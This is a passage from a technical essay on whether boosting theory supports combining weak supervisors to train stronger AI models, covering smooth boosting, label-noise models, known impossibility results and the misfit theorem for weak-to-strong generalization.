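4. Find a classifier with an edge under the new weights, add it to the vote and return to step 2. Stop when the average weight falls below δ.

Every question the vote still gets wrong has a weight of 1, so when the average weight is below δ, the vote is wrong on less than a fraction δ of the questions.

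AdaBoost can put most of the weight on a few examples, but this procedure never gives a question a weight above 1. Boosting methods with such a limit are called *smooth*. Ordinary boosting requires a learner that succeeds on all distributions, even when the developer cares about only one. *The sample complexity of smooth boosting* (Blanc, Hayderi and colleagues, 2024) presents smooth methods as an answer to this drawback. With a limit on the weights, a developer can assume a weaker form of premise 1 and accept a lower accuracy. The table follows from Gopalan and colleagues' version of the lemma, ignoring the small term ε.

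| Most that one question may count, relative to its ordinary share | Accuracy that some vote is sure to reach |
|---|---|
| 1 time | 50% |
| 2 times | 75% |
| 5 times | 90% |
| 10 times | 95% |
| 50 times | 99% |

Suppose three members each miss a different third of 99 questions, and all of them miss the hundredth. Premise 1 fails in its full form. But if no question may count for more than ten times its ordinary share, the hundredth carries at most 10% of the weight. Some member is right on at least two thirds of the remaining weight, so that member has an accuracy of at least 60% and an edge of at least 0.1. The lemma then guarantees a vote that is 95% accurate, and a simple majority is right on 99 of the 100 questions.

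Questions that no supervisor can answer correctly are therefore a serious objection to premise 1 only if there are many of them. A developer who wants a committee because the questions are too hard for any one supervisor should expect many such questions.

Even when the edge exists, it may be so small that the committee has to be very large. Blanc and colleagues illustrate this with a vote-counting task. Suppose each question is a list of 101 coin flips, the correct answer is yes if most are heads, and each supervisor sees only one flip. Each supervisor is right about 54% of the time. A majority vote of all 101 is always right, but a majority vote of 51 of them is right only about 75% of the time. On the closest questions, the correct answer wins by 51 votes to 50, a margin of 1/101, so the edge guaranteed under every weighting is only 1/202.

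Combining the classifiers more cleverly does not remove this requirement in general. Blanc and colleagues prove that there are tasks for which small circuits have an edge of γ on every large set of questions, but any circuit that is right more than 99% of the time must be larger by a factor of about 1/γ². For an edge of 0.1, that factor is on the order of 100. Kumar gives a shorter proof that covers almost all cases of interest.

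### What counts as better than guessing

With more than two options, beating chance is not enough for boosting, as the earlier example with three labels showed. *Of Dice and Games* (Bressan, Brukhim and colleagues, 2024) describes how far boosting can raise each level of accuracy. With four options, chance is 25%, and there are further thresholds at 33% and 50%. A learner that guarantees 30% accuracy under every weighting may allow boosting only to 33%, the accuracy of ruling out one wrong option and guessing among the other three, and a learner that guarantees 40% may allow boosting only to 50%.

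The costs of different errors matter as well. Suppose that accepting a wrong answer costs 1 and rejecting a correct answer costs 0.25. A supervisor who accepts 20% of answers at random has an expected cost of 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 on wrong answers and 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2 on correct ones, without reading any of them. Bressan and colleagues prove that boosting works in such a case exactly when the learner guarantees an expected cost below this level, which for costs w₊ and w₋ is

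$$\frac{w_+w_-}{w_++w_-}$$

### Premise 2: correct labels show what the committee missed

Without an answer key, the company in the exam case might use the committee's majority answers as the key, but this would hide the errors that matter most. In the four-question example, each member agrees with the majority on three questions, including the fourth, which all three members get wrong. AdaBoost would count their answers to the fourth question as correct and reduce its weight from 1/4 to 1/6 after the first round. With the correct key, each member would be right on only two questions and so have no edge, and the developer would know to train a new member.

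Kalai and Servedio prove, under a standard cryptographic assumption, that no efficient booster that treats its weak learner as a black box can bring the error below the noise rate. This counts against the reply that mostly correct labels might be enough.

A better reply is that developers often have correct labels for some questions. *EnsemW2S* (Agrawal, Ding and colleagues, 2026) notes that easy examples are abundant and cheap to label, while hard ones may be too expensive to label or beyond human understanding. If the only obstacle is expense, a developer can buy a few hundred labels for the questions that matter, but if nobody can label the hard questions, premise 2 holds only for easier ones and the argument depends entirely on premise 4.

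The number of labels needed also depends on which form of premise 1 is true. Suppose a learner needs m labelled examples to find a classifier with an edge of γ. Blanc and colleagues show that if the edge exists under every weighting, about m/γ examples are enough in principle for 99% accuracy, although known fast methods use about m/γ². If the edge exists only under smooth weightings, some tasks require about m/γ². For m = 200 and γ = 0.1, these come to 2,000 and 20,000 labels, ignoring constants and logarithms. The weaker form of premise 1 is easier to believe, but it can make premise 2 ten times as demanding here.

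### Premise 3: new members can be trained to order

With small models, a developer can run another round of fine-tuning on whichever examples the current committee gets wrong. Agrawal and colleagues do this for models that write text, in a method called EnsemW2S. They treat each token (a word or part of a word) in an answer as a separate example with its own weight. In each round, they train a new model only on tokens sampled according to these weights, then raise the weights of the tokens it gets wrong. To produce an answer, they add up the models' probabilities for each next token, giving better models more weight. They use at most five rounds.

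A newly trained model may not have an edge, and in Sang and colleagues' experiment AdaBoost's third member was already close to chance. Agrawal and colleagues therefore relax the requirement that each new member's weighted error be below one half. They keep adding members as long as that error is lower than the original pretrained model's error, and they argue that the training error still falls exponentially. But if the pretrained model is wrong more than half the time, this rule allows members whose weighted error is also above one half. The thresholds that Bressan and colleagues describe then rule out any general guarantee of high accuracy, because a token has thousands of possible values.

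Human supervisors fit the premise much less well. Sang and colleagues observe that human ability to evaluate AI stays roughly constant while the models improve. A developer cannot retrain a reviewer's judgement on earlier mistakes, let alone do so for the hundreds of rounds that boosting can require when each supervisor is only slightly better than chance.

A developer could instead recruit people with different strengths, such as experts in different domains, whom Agrawal and colleagues mention as a natural source of complementary supervisors. In each round, the developer would look for the person in the pool who does best under the current weights. But the pool is then a fixed committee, and boosting only calculates vote weights for people whose judgements are already given. By the minimax equivalence, it can produce a near-perfect vote only if some weighting of the pool's judgements is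 near-perfect. The same is true of commercial models that a developer can query but not train.

Sang and colleagues suggest eventually replacing people with an automated evaluator. The strongest student trained so far would supervise the next one, so the supervisor would improve along with the models. This restores the ability to train new supervisors, but each evaluator learns from the judgements of the one before. The procedure doesn't supply the correct labels that premise 2 requires, so later evaluators may keep a mistake they learn from an earlier one.

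### Premise 4: the labelled questions resemble the ones that matter

When labels are limited, the usual plan is to train the committee on easy questions with known answers and have it label the hard ones. Boosting's guarantees don't cover this plan, because they apply only to new questions from the same distribution as the labelled ones.

The guarantee still holds, in a weaker form, after a moderate change in the mix of questions. If every kind of question is at most five times as common among the questions that matter as among the labelled ones, a vote that is wrong on 1% of the labelled distribution will be wrong on at most 5% of the questions that matter. The guarantee doesn't limit errors on kinds of question that never occur among the labelled ones.

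The edge is also most likely to vanish on these questions. If small models have a hard-core set, the questions that people can label easily are probably outside it. Supervisors could then have a large edge under every weighting of the labelled questions but no edge on the hard questions. If they apply a shortcut to the hard questions that works only on easy ones, they could do worse there than random guessing.

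Agrawal and colleagues tested how far the boosting argument applies. They trained committees of small Qwen2.5-3B models on multiple-choice questions and compared each committee with one supervisor trained in the ordinary way. One experiment split the questions randomly into training and test sets, and another trained the models on the easier questions and tested them on the harder ones.

| Questions | Random split: one supervisor | Random split: committee | Easy to hard: one supervisor | Easy to hard: committee |
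|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (science) | 54.0% | 57.0% | 43.0% | 45.8% |
| Quartz (cause and effect) | 81.3% | 85.2% | 81.0% | 82.0% |
| Math-mc (mathematics) | 61.7% | 64.0% | 33.0% | 37.0% |

The committee did better in every case, so boosting on easy questions can improve the labels on hard ones. The gain shrank from 4 points to 1 on Quartz but grew from 2.3 points to 4 on mathematics. But even the committee was right on only 37% of the hard mathematics questions. Boosting needs an accuracy of one half under every weighting of the questions, including the ordinary one. These supervisors fall well short of that, so the theorem neither predicts nor explains the improvement.

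Agrawal and colleagues could score the labels in this test because even the hard questions had known answers. They describe the move from easy to hard questions as a proxy for the move from human to superhuman questions, where correct answers may not exist. Success on the proxy makes premise 4 more plausible for questions slightly beyond the labelled range, but supports it less the further the student's work is from anything people can check.

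### Which committees satisfy the premises

| Committee | Edge under every weighting | Correct labels | New members to order | Labelled questions like those that matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small models with labels for the questions at issue | Plausible outside a hard-core set | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Small models trained on easy questions to label hard ones | Plausible only for the easy questions | Only for the easy questions | Yes | No |
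| Fixed people or models with some labels for the questions at issue | Only if some vote of them is already right throughout | For a sample | No | Yes |
| Fixed people or models with no labels | Unknown | No | No | No |

The argument works best for the committee in the top row, but the developer needs it least there, because enough correct labels could train the strong model directly. Boosting would still help if there were too few labels for that but enough to train an accurate committee, which could then label many more questions of the same kind. In the second row, the theorem covers the easy questions, and the developer has to hope that the result carries over to the hard ones. In the third row, labels can help the developer choose vote weights and compare the vote with the best member, but they cannot remove an error that the whole group shares.

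For the committee in the last row, a developer may assume only that each member's average accuracy is above chance. That is an edge under only the ordinary weighting, and corresponds to the 50% in the top row of the earlier table of weight limits. A majority vote can do even worse. Suppose three supervisors are each right on 60% of yes-or-no questions, and each of the three pairs is wrong together on a separate 20%. The majority is then right on only 40% of the questions. With a very large committee whose members are also each right on 60%, the majority could be right on as little as about 20%.

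The developer needs evidence about how the supervisors' errors overlap before expecting a vote among them to do better than one supervisor chosen at random. Boosting cannot provide that evidence without correct labels.

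## Boosting and learning when the labels are wrong

A company with no answer key could still run a boosting algorithm by treating its supervisors' labels as correct. The result depends on which labels are wrong as well as how many. Learning theorists describe this with *noise models*, which specify how likely each question's label is to be wrong.

### Three kinds of label noise

Under *random classification noise*, every label is wrong with the same probability η, which is below one half. Dana Angluin and Philip Laird proposed this model in 1988. Under *Massart noise*, the probability can differ between questions but never exceeds a bound η, which is also below one half. *Boosting in the Presence of Massart Noise* (Diakonikolas, Kane and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of handwriting, where an annotator is much more likely to mistake a cursive "e" for an "a" than to misread a printed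 capital. Under *agnostic noise*, any set of labels can be wrong, and the label for a given question can be wrong every time.

| Noise | Chance that a question's label is wrong | Supervision that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Random | The same η for every question | A reliable answer that a faulty form flips 30% of the time |
| Massart | Varies, but never above η | One person drawn from a crowd in which most people would answer each question correctly |
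| Agnostic | Anything from never to always | One model with a misconception |

A single model that always gives the same answer to a given question belongs in the last row, because each of its labels is either certain to be right or certain to be wrong. Its mistakes can still act like random noise if the student cannot predict them, as with the random flips that Burns and colleagues used.

The kind of noise in the labels depends on how the company uses its committee. Suppose three supervisors each miss a different third of the questions. If the company uses only one of them, the noise is agnostic. If it draws a supervisor at random for each question, every label is wrong with probability 1/3, which is random noise. Drawing at random doesn't help when most of the committee shares a mistake. On the misleading questions in the earlier 80/30 mixture, a randomly drawn member is wrong 70% of the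 time, which is above the 50% limit for Massart noise, and a majority vote is wrong even more often.

In all three models, only the labels can be wrong. If an adversary can replace questions as well as labels, much less noise is enough to defeat a learner. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, explains a result by Michael Kearns and Ming Li that no learner can guarantee an error below ε once the adversary controls a share ε/(1+ε) of the examples. For a target error of 5%, that share is 4.8%. Suppose two rules agree on a question that makes up 95% of the data and disagree on one that makes up the other 5%. The adversary uses its 4.8% to add copies of the rare question with the wrong label. Each label for that question now appears equally often, so the learner cannot tell from the data which rule is correct. When only labels can be wrong, and the errors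 are random, learning is possible at any noise rate below one half.

### Why AdaBoost concentrates on wrong labels

AdaBoost treats any disagreement between the latest classifier and an example's label as the classifier's mistake, and gives that example more weight. If the label is wrong, though, the classifier may be right.

Suppose 100 of 1,000 training labels are wrong and the first classifier classifies every example correctly. It disagrees with the 100 wrong labels, so AdaBoost measures its error as 10% and reweights the examples until each mislabelled one counts nine times as much as a correctly labelled one. On the reweighted examples, the perfect classifier does no better than chance, and any new classifier that does better must agree with some of the wrong labels.

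AdaBoost can be described as minimizing a total loss. For an example with label y and vote total f(x), let z = y·f(x), which is positive when the vote agrees with the label. A *potential function* φ(z) gives the loss for each value of z, and AdaBoost uses φ(z) = e⁻ᶻ. If the vote strongly contradicts the label, say with z = −5, the loss is about 148. LogitBoost, a related algorithm, uses log(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which is about 5 at the same point. *A more robust boosting algorithm* (2009) uses this difference to explain why LogitBoost copes better with wrong labels. As the vote against a wrong label gets stronger, the loss grows exponentially for AdaBoost but only roughly linearly for LogitBoost.

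### Long and Servedio's counterexample

Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showed in 2008 that a gentler potential is not enough. The full version of their paper, Long and Servedio (2010), in *Random classification noise defeats all convex potential boosters*, covers every potential function that is smooth, convex, never increasing, downward-sloping at zero and close to zero for large z. This includes the potentials of AdaBoost and LogitBoost. For any such function and any random noise rate above zero, there is a dataset with two properties:

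- A weighted vote of the available classifiers is right on every example, so the booster can learn the task from correct labels.
- When the labels are noisy, the booster produces a vote that is wrong on half the examples.

The dataset has four examples, and the correct answer to each is yes. Two classifiers score each example between −1 and 1, where a positive score means yes.

| Example | Copies | First classifier's score | Second classifier's score |
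|---|---|---|---|
| Large-margin example | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Puller | 1 | γ | 5γ |
| Penalizer | 2 | γ | −γ |

The first classifier is right on all four examples, so a vote that ignores the second would be perfect. With correct labels, the booster could keep lowering the loss by giving the first classifier more weight. With noise, the large-margin example is sometimes labeled no, and a large weight on the first classifier then produces a very large loss on the mislabeled copy. The booster therefore keeps this weight moderate, which leaves the vote totals for the other examples close to zero. It can reduce the loss on the puller by giving weight to the second classifier. Each unit of that weight adds 5γ to the puller's total and subtracts γ from the total of each of the two penalizers, so at first the overall loss falls.

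With γ = 0.05, a noise rate of 10% and AdaBoost's potential, the total loss is lowest when the two vote weights are about 1.27 and 2.01. The vote total is then 1.27 for the large-margin example, 0.57 for the puller and −0.04 for each penalizer, so the vote is wrong on both penalizers. The average loss is 0.84, compared with 0.87 for the best vote that uses only the first classifier. The booster has minimized its loss, but the resulting vote is not the most accurate one.

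Neither stopping early nor limiting the vote weights in advance prevents the failure. Long and Servedio also tested a version with 21 ordinary yes-or-no classifiers, which resembles a committee of supervisors. Before they added noise, a simple majority of the 21 was right on all 4,000 examples, though often by only 11 votes to 10. They then flipped 10% of the labels and ran each booster for 100 rounds. The average training error was 33% for AdaBoost, 30% for LogitBoost and 27% for MadaBoost, which limits the weight on any one example. On this data, giving every supervisor an equal vote would have worked much better than boosting.

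#### Whether the potential function is to blame

Many later researchers concluded that noise makes every booster with a convex potential fail. Mansour, Nock and Williamson (2023), in *Random Classification Noise does not defeat All Convex Potential Boosters*, argue that the failure comes from the kind of classifier the booster builds. A weighted vote is a *linear* model, which adds up fixed multiples of the classifiers' scores. In the four-example dataset, it cannot raise the puller's total through the second classifier without lowering the penalizers' totals.

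A decision tree can avoid this trade-off by putting the three distinct examples in separate branches and giving each its own total. With AdaBoost's potential and 10% noise, the total that minimizes the potential in each branch is ½ ln 9, or about 1.10. This is positive, so the tree answers yes every time. *What killed the Convex Booster?* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, presents an algorithm that uses the same general boosting procedure to build several kinds of model. On Long and Servedio's data, the algorithm can fail when it builds a linear model, but it finds the best possible answers when it builds a tree, whatever the noise rate.

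The reply corrects the slogan but is of limited help to someone combining supervisors. A committee with fixed vote weights is a linear model, which is the kind that fails. The analysis also assumes that the training data cover every possible question, with right and wrong labels in their expected proportions. With one noisy label per question, a tree that can isolate each question could memorize the errors. Mansour and colleagues warn against blaming only the model, since the failure needs a particular combination of model, potential and algorithm.

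Another remedy is to change the potential so that the booster gives up on examples it repeatedly gets wrong. Yoav Freund's BrownBoost does this with a non-convex potential, to which Long and Servedio's theorem does not apply. *Non-Convex Boosting Overcomes Random Label Noise* (2014) reports experiments in which BrownBoost coped with random noise, and adds a way to set the algorithm's parameters automatically. The danger is that the booster may also give up on hard questions with correct labels, because they can look the same as easy ones with wrong labels.

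### Boosting down to the noise rate

Kalai and Servedio proved what boosting can guarantee under random noise. They modified an earlier algorithm that sorts questions into groups instead of taking a weighted vote. It starts with all the questions in one group and repeats two operations:

1. Train a weak classifier on one of the groups and split the group according to the classifier's answers.
2. Merge groups whose shares of yes answers are similar, so that the number of groups stays manageable.

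The final answer for each group is whichever answer is more common in it. One wrong label hardly changes a group's proportions, and the algorithm can correct for the noise as a whole. If a share p of a group's correct answers are yes, the expected share of yes labels is p̃ = p(1−η) + (1−p)η, which gives

$$p=\frac{\tilde p-\eta}{1-2\eta}$$

For example, with 20% noise, a group in which 68% of the labels are yes has a true share of yes labels of (0.68 − 0.2)/0.6 = 80%.

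The algorithm can bring the error as close to the noise rate η as the developer likes. This error is measured against the correct answers, so with 20% noise the final classifier is right on almost 80% of questions, which is about as accurate as the labels it learned from. If those labels came from a weak supervisor whose mistakes were random, the performance gap recovered would be roughly zero.

#### Why a black-box booster cannot do better

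Kalai and Servedio also proved that if one-way functions exist, no efficient black-box booster can guarantee an error below η. One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography assumes that they exist. A *black-box* booster may run the weak learner on any labelled examples it can produce and use the resulting classifiers, but may not look inside the learner. It must also work for every class of tasks and every weak learner that meets the definition. An efficient booster runs in polynomial time. With exponential time, a booster could try every guess about which labels are wrong and run ordinary boosting on each version.

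The proof uses a task in which one answer is rare. Suppose that 19% of the correct answers are yes and that 20% of the labels are wrong. A learner can meet the weak-learning condition by always answering no, unless the booster gives it data in which about half the correct answers are yes. The obvious way to do this is to select examples labelled yes, but most of those labels are wrong:

| | Labelled yes | Labelled no |
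|---|---|---|
| Correct answer is yes | 15.2% | 3.8% |
| Correct answer is no | 16.2% | 64.8% |

Only 48% of the examples labelled yes really are yes (15.2 of every 31.4). Even if the booster trains the learner only on these, the learner can always answer no and be right slightly more than half the time. The booster could instead repeat a few examples, half of which might really be yes. The learner in the proof then memorizes the most common label for each repeated example and answers no to everything else. The booster could also try to find the pattern without the learner. To prevent this, Kalai and Servedio use correct answers that look random to any efficient algorithm.

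The barrier comes this close to the noise rate only because the learner's edge is tiny. In this example, the formula gives an edge of 0.8 percentage points, and the theorem rules out an error of 18% or less. If 15% of the answers are yes, the edge is 4.3 points and the theorem rules out only an error of 10% or less. The result therefore shows that the standard definition of a weak learner is too weak to guarantee an error below η, though boosting may still achieve one in some cases.

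#### A stronger weak learner

The barrier disappears if the learner cannot get by with the more common answer. Kalai and Servedio define an *okay learner*, which must do better than chance on the average of two error rates, one for questions whose correct answer is yes and one for questions whose correct answer is no:

$$\tfrac12\Pr[h\neq f\mid f=\text{yes}]+\tfrac12\Pr[h\neq f\mid f=\text{no}]\le\tfrac12-\gamma$$

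Here f is the correct answer and h is the classifier's answer. A classifier that always answers no has error rates of 100% on positive examples and 0% on negative ones, which average to one half, so it fails the test. The condition is equivalent to requiring the covariance between the classifier's answers and the correct ones to be at least some positive amount.

Ordinary accuracy can be misleading here. Suppose the correct answer is yes only when three features are all present, and a classifier says yes only when all three are absent. If every combination is equally common, the classifier is right on 75% of questions, although its yes answers are always wrong. Its error rates on the two classes average 57%, so it is not an okay learner. Given a learner that meets the condition despite random noise, Kalai and Servedio's algorithm can reach any error above zero for any η below one half, but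 it needs more time as η rises.

This is a reason to check accuracy separately on right and wrong answers when choosing supervisors. A supervisor that approves every exam answer may look competent if most are correct, but boosting can learn nothing from it.

### When the noise varies or has no pattern

The guarantees are weaker under Massart noise. Diakonikolas and colleagues gave the first efficient booster for this case, which brings the error arbitrarily close to η, the upper bound on the noise rate. They count disagreements with the noisy labels as errors, so even a perfect classifier would have an error equal to the average noise rate, which can be far below η. If labels are wrong 30% of the time on 5% of the questions and never wrong on the rest, a perfect classifier disagrees with 1.5% of labels, but the theorem guarantees only that the booster's error is at most about 30%. Measured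 against the correct answers, the guaranteed limit is about η/(1−η), or 43%.

Reweighting causes the difficulty. Suppose a question's label is wrong 30% of the time and the vote already favours the correct answer. The booster reduces the weight of correctly labelled copies, because the vote agrees with them, but leaves the wrongly labelled copies at full weight. Once the correct copies fall below 3/7 of full weight, the wrong label carries more total weight than the right one, and the weak learner's guarantee no longer applies. The algorithm therefore sets aside all copies of a question, whichever label they have, when the vote on it becomes too lopsided. It regularly checks its error on the questions set aside and brings them back if the error is too high.

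Diakonikolas and colleagues also proved that no efficient black-box booster can do substantially better, again assuming that one-way functions exist. This holds even when the average noise rate is far below η. A few ambiguous questions can therefore weaken the guarantee for the whole dataset, though they may not reduce a booster's accuracy in practice.

With agnostic noise, a learner cannot promise to find the correct answers, since any of the labels may be wrong. *Agnostic boosting* promises instead to match the labels almost as well as the best rule in some reference class. Its weak learner has a corresponding definition. Let cor(h) be the share of labels that a classifier h matches minus the share it contradicts, so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect match scores 1. For any distribution of labelled examples, the learner must return a classifier h with

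$$\text{cor}(h)\ge\gamma_0\cdot\text{cor}(\text{best rule in the class})-\varepsilon_0$$

If the best rule matches 80% of the labels, its score is 0.6. With γ₀ = 0.2 and ε₀ = 0.02, the weak learner has to score at least 0.1, which means matching 55% of the labels. When no rule in the class does better than chance, the definition requires nothing of the learner.

Recent work has nearly settled how much data this takes. *Revisiting Agnostic Boosting* (Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and colleagues, 2025) proved that boosting is possible whenever γ₀ exceeds ε₀, and greatly reduced the number of examples needed. But its method runs a booster on every possible relabelling of the training set, which takes exponential time. *Sample-Near-Optimal Agnostic Boosting with Improved Running Time* (Da Cunha, Høgsgaard and Paudice, 2026) achieves a similar guarantee in polynomial time if the other quantities are fixed.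 The number of examples needed to come within ε of the best rule grows roughly as 1/(γ₀²ε²), so halving ε takes about four times as many. The new method is still mainly of theoretical interest because, if the weak learner needs ten examples, the bound on calls to it grows as the thirteenth power of the size of the training set.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Agnostic Learning by Imitating*, proved that agnostic learning is as hard as generating labels that no rule in the class can distinguish from the real ones. *Robust Minimax Boosting with Performance Guarantees* (2025) presents a booster whose guarantees hold even when an adversary consistently changes the labels of the most influential examples.

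The agnostic guarantee has a serious drawback for weak-to-strong training, because success is measured by agreement with the labels. Suppose a weak supervisor is wrong on 30% of questions in a consistent way, and the class contains both the correct rule and one that reproduces the supervisor's answers. The correct rule disagrees with 30% of the labels and the copy with none, so a successful agnostic learner will choose a rule close to the copy.

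### How a student can beat its labels

Students often end up more accurate than their supervisors, even though efficient boosters cannot guarantee an error below the noise rate. Kalai and Servedio's booster is not told which class of tasks it faces. This matters because each class in their proof contains exactly one rule, so anyone who knew the class could answer every question without seeing a label. A pretrained student is better placed than the booster because it favours some rules over others before it is trained on any weak labels.

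Angluin and Laird showed in 1988 how a restricted set of rules can overcome random noise. A rule that is wrong on a share e of questions disagrees with a noisy label in two cases, when the rule is wrong and the label is right, or when the rule is right and the label is wrong. Its expected disagreement with the labels is

$$e(1-\eta)+(1-e)\eta=\eta+(1-2\eta)\,e$$

With 30% noise, a perfect rule disagrees with 30% of the labels, a rule that is wrong on 10% of questions disagrees with 34%, and a rule that is wrong on half disagrees with 50%. The noise narrows the gaps between these rates but does not change their order. A student with enough examples can therefore get close to the correct rule by choosing the rule in the class that disagrees with the fewest labels, and its error can approach zero even though 30% of its labels are wrong.

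The class must contain the correct rule or a close approximation, and it must be small enough that no rule in it can fit the random flips by luck. Diochnos shows that finding the rule with the fewest disagreements can also be computationally hard, even for simple classes, such as rules that require every feature on some list to be present. Angluin and Laird's theorem bounds the number of examples needed, not the computing time, so it does not contradict the limit on efficient boosters.

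#### What noise costs, and what a committee saves

Random label noise increases the number of questions a learner needs by a factor of roughly 1/(1−2η)². This follows from comparing the correct rule with a rival on the questions where they give different answers. Each noisy label supports the correct rule with probability 1 − η and the rival with probability η. Over n such questions, the correct rule leads by (1 − 2η)n labels on average, with random variation on the order of √n. For the lead to be reliable, n has to be proportional to 1/(1−2η)².

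With one supervisor whose error rate η is 0.3, learning takes 1/0.4², or 6.25, times as many questions as it would with error-free answers. If three independent supervisors each have that error rate, their majority vote is wrong 21.6% of the time, which reduces the factor to 1/0.568², or 3.1.

| Supervisors per question | Labels that are wrong | Questions needed, relative to correct labels | Individual judgements needed, on the same scale |
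|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.0% | 6.25 | 6.25 |
| 3 | 21.6% | 3.1 | 9.3 |
| 9 | 9.9% | 1.6 | 14.0 |

The committee halves the number of questions the student needs, but with enough data, one supervisor leads the student to the same rule as three or nine. The committee also uses more judgements in total, as the last column shows. If questions are plentiful and judgements are expensive, the company should ask one supervisor about each question and use more questions. A committee makes sense here only if questions are scarce or training on more of them would cost too much.

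This conclusion assumes that the noise is random, though a weaker form holds for some adversaries. If an adversary gets a random chance to flip each label but may decline to use it, every label is still correct with probability at least 1 − η, and Diochnos shows that learning takes no more data than under random noise. More data doesn't help with consistent mistakes, because it repeats them. To raise the best accuracy the student can reach, a committee has to make such mistakes rarer or harder for the student to learn.

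### Adding a few trusted labels

Some methods use a crowd for most of the labels and a trusted expert for a few. In *Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017), Pranjal Awasthi and colleagues study a pool in which some fraction of the labellers are always correct and the rest may give any answer, even a deliberately misleading one. They assume that an efficient algorithm could learn the task from correct labels.

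The simplest plan is to collect enough votes on each question to be confident that every majority is right, then train on the results. This takes many votes per question when the dataset is large, because even a small chance of error on each question adds up. If 70% of the labellers are perfect and there are 10,000 questions, a standard bound shows that about 173 votes per question are enough to be 99% sure of getting them all right.

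Awasthi and colleagues reduce the cost by collecting votes while the learning is under way. They use Schapire's construction with three classifiers:

1. Collect many votes on a small set of questions and train the first classifier on the results.
2. Look for questions that the first classifier gets wrong. For each new question, ask a few labellers and stop as soon as their majority agrees with the classifier. Most questions need only a few votes.
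3. Collect careful votes on a small set made up equally of questions the first classifier seems to get right and questions it seems to get wrong, and train the second classifier on those.
4. Train the third classifier and combine all three as in Schapire's original version.

If clearly more than half the labellers are perfect, the average number of votes per question stays constant however large the dataset is. Boosting works here despite noisy votes because it uses careful voting only on the few questions needed to train each classifier.

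When perfect labellers are a minority, the others could outvote them on every question, so the method also needs trusted labels. Suppose 30 of 100 labellers are perfect. They all give the same answer, so a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question can get at most 70 votes. If more than 70 labellers agree, their answer must be right. Otherwise at least 30 are on each side, and one trusted label allows the company to dismiss at least 30 who were wrong. At most 70 labellers then remain, 30 of them perfect. A second split with at least 30 on each side would leave at most 40, so perfect labellers would be a majority after two trusted labels.

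The method's weakness is that it assumes some labellers are perfect. If the 30 best labellers share even one mistake, their unanimous answer can be wrong, and a trusted label on that question would lead the company to dismiss all 30. Small models that are each right 70% of the time do not meet this assumption.

Jacob Steinhardt, Gregory Valiant and Moses Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, allow reliable raters to make some errors and to be a minority. In their setting, n people rate n items, and an unknown share α of the people are reliable. The others may behave in any way, including working together. A manager can check a few items personally, and wants to select nearly all the good items while keeping the share of bad ones in the selection below ε. Votes alone cannot identify the good items, because a group of dishonest raters could be as large and as consistent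 as the reliable group, so the manager uses their own ratings to decide which group to trust.

The number of items that the manager and each rater must rate does not grow with n. If β is the share of items that are good, the manager needs to rate about 1/(βε²) items and each rater about 1/(βα³ε⁴), ignoring constants and logarithms. With half the items good, 30% of the raters reliable (α = 0.3) and a target of 10% bad items (ε = 0.1), that is about 200 items for the manager and 740,000 for each rater. No person could rate that many items, but a small model could.

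Both schemes reduce the number of trusted labels needed, but someone must still provide them, so neither scheme helps with work that no available expert can judge. A developer could use them when expert judgement is slow, for example if a specialist needs a day to check each proof.

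## What a stronger student takes from several weak supervisors

Burns and colleagues found with their artificial supervisors that a student doesn't copy every mistake in its labels. Theorists have worked out which mistakes it does copy, which affects how a company should weight its supervisors.

### Mistakes the student cannot represent

*Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur, 2024) studies supervisors who give numerical scores, and measures error as the average squared difference from the correct score. The student keeps the features it learned in pretraining and learns only how to combine them, as when a developer trains just the last layer of a network, so it can reproduce only some patterns of scores.

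Suppose each question has three independent features, u, z and v, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. The correct score is u, but the weak supervisor's score is u + 0.6z + 0.8v. The square of each feature averages 1 and the product of any two averages 0, so the supervisor's mean squared error is 0.6² + 0.8² = 1. If the student's representation contains u and z but not v, its best fit to the supervisor's scores is u + 0.6z. The student learns the mistake involving z but not the one involving v, so its mean squared error is 0.6² = 0.36.

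The *misfit* is the average squared difference between the student's scores and the supervisor's. Here it is 0.8² = 0.64, which is exactly how much the student improves on its supervisor.

Geometry explains why the two are equal. Each possible way of scoring the questions can be treated as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to their average squared difference. The scorings that the student can produce form a flat surface. Training moves the student to the point on that surface nearest to the supervisor, called the supervisor's *projection*. If the correct scoring also lies on the surface, the supervisor, the student and the truth form a right triangle, with the right angle at the student. By Pythagoras' theorem, the supervisor's error then equals the student's error plus the misfit.

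Charikar and colleagues prove a more general version in which the student's options need only form a *convex* set, one that contains every weighted average of any two of its members. The angle at the student may then be wider than a right angle but never narrower. If it were narrower, a small step from the student towards the truth would stay inside the set and end up closer to the supervisor, so the student would not have been at the nearest point. This gives

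$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}$$

Misfit can be measured without correct labels, so the theorem lets a developer measure the student's improvement without an answer key, provided the student can represent the truth. If the correct score were u + v and the supervisor always gave it, the student could learn only u. The misfit would be 1, but the student would be worse than its supervisor by 1. The theorem still holds, with small error terms, if the student can come close to the truth and sees enough examples. In Charikar and colleagues' experiments on synthetic and real data, the improvement nearly matched the misfit.

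*Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extends the result to classifiers trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss for classification. If the set of models available to the student is not convex, the paper analyses averages of k students instead, which adds an error term that shrinks as k grows.

### Mistakes that similar questions correct

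A student may also be able to represent a mistake and still not learn it. Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, consider a supervisor that judges reviews by two rules. It labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible", and abstains on the rest. A student that only counts words can reproduce these rules exactly by giving those two words large weights and all others none. It then repeats every mistake and has no basis for labelling the other reviews. A student built on a pretrained sentence representation does better than the rules and also gives reasonable answers where they abstain.

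The second student places reviews with similar meanings close together. Suppose the rules label "an incredible waste of two hours" positive but label many similar complaints correctly. Because the student treats similar reviews alike, it could match the wrong label only by getting those other complaints wrong too. That would increase its overall disagreement with the labels, so training favours the correct answer.

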